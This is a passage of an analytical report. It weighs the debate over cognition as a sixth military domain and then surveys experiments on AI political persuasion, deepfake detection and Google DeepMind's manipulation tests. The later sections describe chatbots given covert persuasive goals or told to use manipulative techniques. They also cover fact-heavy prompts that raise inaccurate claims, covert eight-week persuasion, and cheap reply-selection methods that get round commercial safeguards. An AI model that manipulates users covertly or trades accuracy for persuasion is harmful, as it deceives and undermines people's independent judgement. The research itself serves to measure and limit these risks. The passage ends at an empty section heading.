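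Du Cluzel writes that neuroweapons have "demonstrated utility" in both conventional and irregular warfare, and that products of brain research could alter memory, impulse control, mood, trust and empathy. The study's examples of that utility are old: nerve gas, amphetamines, sedatives, sleep deprivation and emotionally provocative propaganda. Some of these plainly work, but armies already handle them as chemical warfare, military medicine or psychological operations. It is easy to show that neuroweapons exist when the term is broad enough to include propaganda.

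The rest of the support is mostly investment and official interest. Du Cluzel mentions research programmes at two American defence and intelligence agencies, a 2014 US report that judged the field to have matured considerably, and China's brain project. An annex describes how China recruits foreign neuroscientists and uses patent law to its advantage. These are reasons to watch the field, but research budgets show what governments hope for, and none of these items measures an effect on an enemy's judgement.

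The advocates have been more cautious elsewhere. In their chapter of the NATO proceedings, Bernard Claverie and du Cluzel write that most of the imagined threats "remain science-fiction". They add that some projects are funded and that researchers have tested a few, such as implants and devices that extend sight and hearing. Those are mainly ways to enhance one's own soldiers, who, unlike an enemy population, can agree to surgery and see a doctor afterwards. Al-Rodhan, who accepts the sixth-domain framing, says only that brain-computer interfaces and similar technologies "could eventually" open new vulnerabilities.

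Drugs are the nearest thing to a working weapon against cognition, but they have limits. In 2002, Russian security forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. The gas knocked out the gunmen but also killed more than a hundred hostages, because nobody could control the dose each person breathed in. It shut down people's thinking, but it reached them through a ventilation system, and a planner would treat it as a chemical attack on a building. Hofstetter and Jossen make the same point about NBIC in general, arguing that even if these technologies produce new capabilities, they may well take effect in the existing domains too.

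The remaining candidate for a unique capability is psychological profiling. Du Cluzel credits the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which harvested data from millions of Facebook users, with "a window into the minds of people". But Britain's data protection regulator, which seized the firm's records, reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that some people inside it doubted the accuracy of the results. Conversational language models may have changed this, but du Cluzel's study is too early to offer evidence about them. For now, the claim to unique capabilities rests on techniques that other branches already have and on technologies that nobody has shown to work on an unwilling population.

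### The reply from two Swiss officers

Hofstetter and Jossen accept that cognition matters in war. They ask whether a commander would plan better if cognition were counted as a domain. They treat the domains as a model of warfare and draw on the philosopher Herbert Stachowiak, who held that a model represents something, leaves out most of its features, and serves particular people for a particular purpose. This model serves operational planners, who work between the politicians who set strategy and the units that fight, and who look days to years ahead.

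Hofstetter and Jossen begin with what the model should represent, and turn to Clausewitz. He defined war as an act of violence to compel an opponent to do our will. Although the aim concerns the opponent's will, he pictured the fight itself as physical, like a wrestling match in which each fighter uses force to throw the other and leave him unable to resist. Hofstetter and Jossen add that a wrestler in a chokehold will pass out however determined he is.

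Hofstetter and Jossen use bombing as their practical example. NATO's air raids in 1999 preceded the capitulation of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, but bombing civilians to break their morale achieved little in the Second World War, and Russian bombardment has not persuaded Ukrainians to surrender. Because similar physical acts affected people's will so differently, Hofstetter and Jossen want plans to deal with the acts, which commanders control, and to leave the breaking of will to a "philosophy" of war. They praise President Zelenskyy's performance but think it would have counted for much less if Ukraine's forces had lacked the means to fight.

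Their main argument adds a seventh criterion to Allen and Gilbert's six. A domain should make military operations less complex overall by containing a significant number of interactions compared with those that cross into other domains. Air and land meet this criterion. For example, an air staff can work out most of its refuelling, escorts and flight paths without consulting the army, though the two must agree on some things.

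Suppose a campaign has 12 tasks, any two of which might affect each other. A single staff has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs to check. If two staffs take six tasks each, each has 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, or 30 between them, and the other 36 pairs link one staff's work to the other's. If only four of those 36 matter, the staffs can work apart and hold a short meeting, but if 30 matter, they have to meet about nearly everything, and the division has created a second headquarters without saving any work.

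Cognition looks like the second case. Commanders who want to broadcast a call for a garrison to surrender must wait until ground troops have surrounded it, and they can promise safe passage only if the infantry will honour it. A decoy meant to mislead an enemy fleet depends on where the real ships are going. The broadcast and the decoy are almost unrelated. Hofstetter and Jossen conclude that a cognitive effect has more to do with the domain where it arises than with other cognitive effects, and they would leave the broadcast to the land commander and the decoy to the naval one. They find it hard to imagine a military operation wholly within a cognitive domain.

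### Would cyberspace pass the same test?

The seventh criterion may exclude too much. Claverie and du Cluzel describe cyberspace as the domain that connects all the others, and if they are right, it too has an unusually large share of interactions that cross its boundary. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Warfare Beyond Domains* argues that American forces cannot separate their strengths and weaknesses in cyberspace from their ability to win on land, at sea, in the air or in space. Space has a similar problem, since military satellites mostly provide navigation, communications and images to forces on Earth.

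Le Guyader argues that no existing domain is independent of the others. Planes take off from land or from ships, ships dock in harbours, and satellites contain computers. The official boundaries also overlap. The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* gives American definitions in which the maritime domain includes the airspace above the sea and the air domain begins at the Earth's surface, so a patrol aircraft over the Atlantic is in both.

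This doesn't refute Hofstetter and Jossen, whose criterion requires only that enough interactions stay inside a domain. Many do stay inside cyberspace, where defenders patch software and hunt intruders. *Cyberspace* (2011), from the US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), notes that an enemy can destroy parts of cyberspace itself, which is impossible with the air or the sea. Defenders therefore have to work constantly to keep the networks in existence, whether or not an army is moving. Cyberspace might narrowly meet the criterion, but nobody can say for certain, because Hofstetter and Jossen count no interactions and never say how many would be "significant".

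They also assume, without measuring it, that cognitive effects have little influence on one another. *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare* (Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor, 2026), a paper for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, suggests the opposite. It describes a society as a network with five layers: shared standards of truth, values, group identities, social trust, and ideas about the future. The same people appear in every layer, so damage can spread from one layer to another. A campaign that discredited a country's newspapers might weaken trust in its courts, and then its citizens' willingness to accept an election result. If that happens often, cognition has many internal interactions and could meet the seventh criterion. But the framework is theoretical, and it would take data from real societies to show how often such cascades occur.

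The reading of Clausewitz is also open to challenge. He also wrote that a war is not over while the enemy's will remains unbroken, even if the enemy has lost its army and territory. Milošević gave in while much of his army was still intact, which makes him an awkward example for a purely physical model. The chokehold analogy describes a fight to unconsciousness, but most wars end before that, when one side decides to stop. None of this establishes that the mind is a domain, however, because something can decide wars and still be a poor way to divide up the planning.

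The reply is weakest on peacetime. Hofstetter and Jossen reason that anything affecting civilians belongs to the land domain, presumably because civilians live on land. By that reasoning, the army would be responsible for dealing with Doppelgänger's forged news pages, which can't be what most governments want. They do say that non-military matters arise at the strategic level, above the planners they have in mind. But the advocates of a sixth domain are mainly worried about those matters, in particular campaigns that target civilians for years without any fighting. The two sides are largely answering different questions. The Swiss officers have the better case for a headquarters fighting a war, but they have much less to offer a government facing a hostile campaign in peacetime.

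### An information domain or a cross-cutting dimension

Hofstetter and Jossen allow for an information domain, which could cover propaganda and counter-propaganda, while the land, sea or air commander would still be responsible for deceiving enemy troops. An information domain has the practical advantage that officers can see its contents. They can count posts, trace accounts and ask a hosting company to take down a site, but they have to infer beliefs from surveys or behaviour.

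Even so, the methods are immature. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Managing the New Era of Deterrence and Warfare* treats information as a domain in which nations manoeuvre, but finds no well-understood way to display information operations so that a commander could act on them. An information commander would have no equivalent of an air commander's radar picture. Hofstetter and Jossen don't test an information domain against their own seventh criterion, which it may meet no better than cyberspace does.

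The other alternative is to treat cognition as a dimension of every domain, as the US Army does with its human dimension. This suits the surrender broadcast well, since each commander has to consider how an action will look to the people it affects. It is a poor fit for Doppelgänger, because a duty shared by every commander can easily be neglected, and a peacetime campaign against civilians may not involve any of those commanders. A country could sensibly treat cognition as a dimension in military planning and have a civilian office deal with hostile campaigns against the public.

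### Whether "war" is the right word

All these options keep the language of war, which some critics reject. Dorigoni's milder objection is that it makes governments reactive. A more serious one is that it can be hard to tell who the enemy is. In an air war, radar operators can usually tell which aircraft are hostile. But a false story about a vaccine may come from a foreign agency, a frightened parent, or a parent repeating what the agency wrote. The 2024 collection that includes Wasinger's *Then we will fight in the shade* opens with a warning that democratic leaders find it very hard to tell foreign manipulation from "a purely domestic undercurrent".

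The advocates' vocabulary makes this worse. Du Cluzel writes that cognitive warfare aims to turn everyone into a weapon, and quotes Cole and Le Guyader on "an embedded fifth column" in which people unknowingly serve a competitor's plans. They mean that citizens are victims, but a fifth column is a group of traitors, and a government that thinks in those terms may start to treat dissent as enemy action. Al-Rodhan shares some of this worry and warns that very restrictive defences can damage the openness they are supposed to protect.

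The criteria for a domain lead to the same difficulty. Allen and Gilbert require that both sides can be present and that one side can exert control. If the contested minds belong to a country's own citizens, then success, taken literally, means that its military controls public opinion at home. Few people would want that, though they are usually glad when their own air force controls the sky over their city.

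Calling the mind a "domain" also suggests that one's own side will attack there. In the NATO proceedings, General Eric Autellet, then deputy chief of the French armed forces, writes that France must if necessary be able to "penetrate" its adversaries' brains and make them act as it wishes. In the foreword, Philippe Montocchio, a retired French general in NATO's science organisation, asks whether disinformation could officially become one of the alliance's responses, but does not answer. *Cognitive warfare and the use of force*, published by the Norwegian outlet Stratagem, calls for NATO to resolve such legal and ethical questions before it considers a sixth domain.

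The military language has some merit. The Chinese and Russian officers who write about minds as targets already use it, and du Cluzel may be right that a formal declaration would get the attention of governments that have ignored the issue. Cyberspace went through a similar argument. The RAF officer Paul Withers noted in Air Power Review that its status as a domain was controversial and that some people wanted to limit its militarisation. But cyber defenders mostly protect machines, and a soldier can guard a server without a view on what its users believe. For the mind, the objection to the word "war" seems stronger than the technical objections to "domain".

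### What the label changes

An American strategy paper, *Cyberspace Domain*, describes domains as the places where the military provides "doctrine, training, and the necessities for war". NATO's experience with cyberspace partly supports this description. Two years after NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain, it opened a Cyberspace Operations Centre at its military headquarters in Belgium. Le Guyader wants the surveillance system due to replace NATO's AWACS radar planes in 2035 to cover all six domains. It would have to detect attacks that, according to Le Guyader, last anywhere from a picosecond to several generations.

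A separate domain can also cut specialists off from the people who need them. The Cipher Brief criticizes the American cyber domain for producing "stovepipes": commanders at lower levels often didn't know which cyber tools could help them, and had no authority to use them. Commanders might likewise lose access to psychological operations teams if a cognitive command took those teams away from the brigades they now support.

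A military activity can also get money and staff without being a domain. US Special Operations Command has a large budget and a four-star commander, although special operations are not a domain. NATO has paid for research on cognitive warfare, written a concept and appointed Krewson as its expert on the subject, all without a sixth domain. The military also sometimes redraws the boundaries of domains when nothing physical has changed. By 2015 there was a proposal to make the electromagnetic spectrum the sixth domain, and taosecurity (2015) recalled in *Domain Creep Maybe Not* that the Pentagon's 2006 strategy had included use of the spectrum in its definition of cyberspace.

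Calling the mind a domain of war would make the most difference in peacetime, when it is unclear who should act. Suppose someone copies a health ministry's website a week before an election and posts false advice on the copy. In most NATO countries, the ministry would publish a correction, a civilian cyber agency would ask the host to remove the page, and the police might open a case. A military command responsible for the cognitive domain would have grounds to join the response, and to monitor what the country's own voters were reading in case it happened again.

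## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion

The case for a sixth domain depends on a capability that ordinary propaganda units lack, and du Cluzel wrote too early to say whether conversational AI would provide such a capability. Researchers have since tested whether language models can change people's political views, in randomised experiments with more than 100,000 participants in total.

The researchers recruit adults from an online panel of paid survey-takers. Each participant rates how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposal to raise a tax. Software then randomly assigns some participants to a written conversation with a model instructed to persuade them, and the rest to a control group that chats about something neutral or has no conversation. A few minutes later everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups. Comparing each person's second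 rating with their first would be less reliable, because people often give a slightly different answer when they see a question twice.

A 20-point effect in one paper can reflect the same change in opinion as a 10-point effect in another, because some teams report average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 while others report the percentage of people who support a policy. If everyone in a group moves from 45 to 55 on the scale, and support means scoring above 50, average agreement rises by 10 points but support rises from 0% to 100%. Opinions in real groups are more spread out, so the difference between the two measures is smaller.

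### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the largest experiments. In three studies, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

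Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points on the 100-point scale, while a conversation with the same model moved them by 10.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger British samples made it much easier to detect a difference of this size.

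Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. The effect rose by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training. By that estimate, a model with 100 times the computing power of the best ones of early 2025 would add 3.2 points to a baseline of 10.6. Yet two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The two had different post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from general text.

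The team also trained models specifically to persuade. It used about 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted how far each reply would change the other person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models, from a baseline of 7.3, but only about 0.6 to that of commercial ones. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference. With the selection method, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An operator with little money could therefore avoid commercial models and any safeguards their developers have built in.

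Personalisation mattered least, which counts against the expectation that AI will manipulate each citizen individually. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and others also received their age, gender, party and similar details. This information added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. The result doesn't rule out a larger effect from better profiling, because the models had no browsing histories or biometric data, the sources Al-Rodhan has in mind. It also measures only the benefit of having information about someone in advance. A chatbot without a profile can still respond to what people write and answer their objections, so the baseline may already include part of the benefit of tailoring.

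The wording of the instructions made more difference. A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and a prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. The basic prompt did better than prompts that asked for appeals to the listener's moral values or for "deep canvassing", a technique in which canvassers ask questions and listen without judging.

### More claims, less accuracy

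The prompts that persuaded best also led models to make the most factual claims. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 with other prompts. On average, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims, which they call information density, explains 44% of the variation in effects across all their conditions. They randomised the prompts but not the number of claims, so some other feature of the conversations may have caused part of the effect.

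Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to a fact-checking model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the information prompt cut the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The team also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 if they started out opposed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 claims, of which about one was false.

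The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, gives a likelier explanation for the false claims, which is that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. A propagandist therefore gains nothing by asking for lies, though a request for as many facts as possible will probably produce some false claims.

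These results also count against the idea that people reject any evidence they dislike. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Ethan Porter of George Washington University, who took no part in the research, says that facts can be the basis of successful persuasion even when they conflict with prior beliefs. Kahan's experiment on motivated reasoning tested whether people could read a table correctly on their own. A chatbot interprets the evidence for them and answers their objections, which may explain how both findings can be true.

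### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues, writing in Nature, tried to change a more firmly held view, people's choice of national leader. About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the previous two elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by only 1.5 points.

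The effects were larger when the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. The chatbots shifted opposition voters there by about 10 points. The biggest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Familiarity may be the reason, since Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years and few people can have had settled views on psychedelics. This would also fit the finding that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. If so, a foreign operator would have more success swaying opinion on an obscure treaty than on a famous candidate. However, familiarity doesn't obviously explain the gap between the United States and Poland.

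The chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those on the other side, although all had instructions to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suspect an imbalance in the models' knowledge. They also compare the results with a realistic estimate that political advertising changes less than one percentage point of votes. The comparison is loose because Lin's team measured preferences and intentions, not votes. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (journal press release, Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), which someone running a covert campaign would hide.

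### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it tests chatbots and an advertisement in the same experiment, though for only one policy. The experiment was part of a project with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In August 2025, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate making pro-immigration arguments. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video by 13.5.

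Part of that gap may exist because the conversations took longer than the short film. In the median conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, and the participant also had to reply. A longer film might have done better. A campaign choosing between the two may not care about the reason for the gap, as long as voters would spend the extra minutes with the chatbot.

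The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. The researchers meant to show some participants a video against raising the federal minimum to $15 an hour, but a technical fault showed them a blank page instead. The team moved those people into the control group and used the video's effect from an earlier experiment, which was 9.7 points. It then reweighted the older results so that the two samples matched on ten characteristics. This lowered the figure to 5.9 points but could not correct for unmeasured differences between the samples. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead was 7.7 points with the adjustment but only 3.9 without it.

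Chen and colleagues also reused the information prompt from the Science study word for word and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, in November 2025, the prompt's effect depended on the model.

| Model | Effect with a plain prompt (points) | Effect with the information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
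| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The margins of error are wide, and Claude's gain could easily be chance. GPT-5's loss is harder to dismiss as chance, since the older GPT-4.1 had also dropped in August, from 17.1 to 12.7. To find out why, the team had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Opinions shifted more when the chatbot suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, but not when it cited more sources and numbers. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a chatbot may start suggesting actions once the other person begins to agree. Even so, the finding that more facts mean more persuasion may not hold for every model.

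No model refused to persuade a participant in the first experiment. In the second, Claude declined once and set out both sides of the argument. Both policies are ordinary subjects of democratic debate, so the near-total compliance is weak evidence of how models would respond to a request for threats or lies.

### Paid human persuaders

Early comparisons of AI and human persuasion had no clear winner. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI was about as persuasive as humans on average, but results varied widely. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave the humans a financial reason to try hard. The persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards particular answers, some of them wrong. But few people have strong feelings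 about quiz answers, and the human persuaders had no special skill.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters chose the ten British policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The project used six AI models, but the newest, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were used only in the later contests with the canvassers. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

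| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. The gap narrowed slightly, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

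Speed and length seem to explain most of the AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment also put the humans at a disadvantage, because they couldn't paste text or type while they waited for an answer. A working propagandist can keep a file of prepared replies, so the AI's advantage over such a person might be smaller in a single conversation, but no person could hold thousands of conversations at once.

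Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuasion differs from manipulation because it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. But few people could inspect 37 claims in about 15 minutes.

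### From opinions to actions

Influence operations are often meant to make people act, and a changed opinion doesn't guarantee that they will. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether people would sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. The 14,779 British participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

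The methods that changed opinions most were not those that gained the most signatures. In the second experiment, the information prompt was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign, with an effect of 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies had an effect of 23.7 points on signing. The team found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, but it could have missed a moderate one because it had only eight strategies to compare in one experiment and 15 combinations of model and prompt in the other.

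Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An operator who wanted crowds or complaints might therefore target sympathisers without trying to convert opponents. But signing a petition takes little effort, and these experiments don't show that a chatbot could get anyone to join a protest.

The contest with human experts ended with a similar test involving money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21p, and one with a canvasser increased it by 7p. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

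### Newer models and warning labels

Models have become much better at mathematics and programming since the 2025 experiments, but their persuasive effects have not obviously grown. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in July 2026, using the information prompt from the Science study. Agreement rose by 12.6 points on the 100-point scale. In the Science study, the newer version of GPT-4o achieved 11.8 points on a wider range of issues, whereas the 2026 experiment used 60 issues on which people had proved relatively easy to persuade. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure is a simple before-and-after change, but it gives no sign of a large increase. People's willingness to change their minds may limit how persuasive models can become.

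Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mainly studied warnings. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no difference (the shift was 13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone had already realised they were talking to a chatbot. A notice that also revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the effect to 6.3 points. Such a notice helps where a campaign discloses its purpose voluntarily or because the law requires it, which excludes most influence operations.

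Distrust of a model's origin seems to protect people from persuasion less than one might expect. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that participants expressed less trust in a foreign model but still moved towards its position. Suspecting a model of political bias may protect them more, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found the effect described in its title in three-round conversations about economic misconceptions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a model also shifted people's opinions, even when the model had no instructions to persuade them.

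### Attention, time and opposition

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and nearly all were paid, whereas in ordinary life a person can close the chat window. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The stealth chatbot moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point over the eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

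Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. That seems right for campaigns that have to attract an audience, but a chatbot that people already use could have a small effect on a great many of them. If 40% of voters used it and each moved by one point, national support would change by 0.4 points. A campaign with the 21-point conversation would have to reach about 2% of voters to do the same. Only a developer, or someone who had tampered with a popular model, could try to shift opinion through a chatbot already in wide use, and an effect of one point on a single policy is too small to support a strong conclusion.

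Most experiments measure opinion within minutes of the conversation, and the effect shrinks afterwards. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin's team found that about a third did. In the follow-up to the contest with human experts, five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The remaining 1.9 points are evidence that participants weren't merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that needed votes in November would gain little from a single round of conversations in February, and nobody yet knows whether repeating them would sustain the effect.

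The experiments also have participants rate a policy just after hearing the case for it, before anyone argues against it. In an election, a voter might hear from both campaigns on the same evening. If each campaign's chatbot moved that voter four points toward its own side, the net effect would be close to zero, even though separate experiments would correctly measure a four-point effect for each. The published effects are therefore most relevant where only one side is trying to persuade people, such as on a local issue that no opponent has noticed or in a country whose government controls the available chatbots.

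### Whether people can spot a deepfake

AI can also forge evidence of what someone said or did. Researchers test whether people notice by showing them a mix of real and AI-generated items and asking which are which. Random guessing would score 50%.

People also struggle to tell computer-generated faces from real ones. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, 315 participants classified 48% of portraits correctly, which is close to chance. Another group, who received training and feedback, reached 59%. A third group rated the artificial faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones. Such portraits suit fake accounts, whose operators need only a plausible stranger for the profile picture.

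Fake voices are a little easier to detect. In 2023, Kimberly Mai and colleagues played recordings in English and Mandarin to 529 people, who caught 73% of the fakes. Two years later, Farid, Sarah Barrington and Emily Cooper tested clones of particular people's voices. Listeners recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time, and they took a clone and a real recording for the same speaker about 80% of the time. The 80% figure matters more for a forged order or a fraudulent phone call, because the listener is trying to recognise a colleague and has no reason to suspect a clone.

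Matthew Groh and colleagues found in 2024 that people were better at telling real political speeches from fake ones when they could see and hear the speaker than when they read a transcript. Participants relied more on how the politician spoke than on the words. Deepfakes with computer-generated voices fooled them more often than those with a voice actor, so this advantage is likely to shrink as synthetic speech improves. In the same year, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found that average accuracy at detecting deepfakes was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images. None of these averages was reliably better than chance.

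Even these scores may overstate how well the public can spot fakes. The participants knew that some items were fake and were looking for them, and most of the forgeries were made with software that is now several years old. However, laboratory tests also remove context that helps in real life, where a journalist who receives a startling video can ask who filmed it.

Deepfake videos are not necessarily more persuasive than the same false claims in audio or text. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented made-up political scandals to Americans as deepfake videos, audio recordings or written reports. Nearly half of those who saw the videos believed them, but the audio and written versions deceived people about as often.

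In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British adults versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. About one in six viewers believed it, and a third weren't sure. Versions that hid the deception left more people uncertain than one that revealed it, and the uncertain viewers had less trust in news on social media. This is closer than most persuasion experiments to the harm that du Cluzel and Dorigoni describe, because the video left some viewers doubting what they saw without persuading them of anything.

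## Tests of AI models for manipulation and repeated propaganda

A chatbot can change someone's mind by making good arguments or by frightening them, and most persuasion experiments count both as success. Developers need to tell the two apart, because a model that could never persuade anyone would be of little use for explaining a tax or a medical test. They also have to worry about outsiders planting false stories online, hoping chatbots will repeat them. Tests for these problems examine what the model writes, and some also examine how it affects people.

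### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In March 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a test of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The studies had 10,101 participants in total.

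Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read short written arguments on "flip cards", while the rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini. Both the cards and the chatbot favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to reading one-sided arguments. All the chatbots had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. Half had instructions not to invent facts or deceive, and the other half had explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques.

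Participants then gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake an extra dollar on their strategy. In the health studies, they compared two supplements for a problem such as poor sleep, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. British and Indian participants had sums in their own currencies. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants this at the end.

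The first three rows of the table cover only people who started out disagreeing with the chatbot or the cards, while the last three cover everyone.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on an investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on a supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
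| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked money on an investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect look larger than a comparison of percentages would. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the manipulative chatbot and 175 did not, while 153 changed sides after reading the cards and 282 did not. The odds ratio is (327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282), or about 3.4, although the share of people who changed sides less than doubled, from 35% with the cards to 65% with the chatbot.

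The chatbots were most effective in finance, perhaps because people had no settled opinion of a fictional fund. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation also helped people engage with the technical details, so some of the effect may come from good explanation. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate fair arguments from manipulative ones. Finance was also the only subject in which the chatbots clearly affected what people did with their money. The small differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance.

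### Propensity and efficacy

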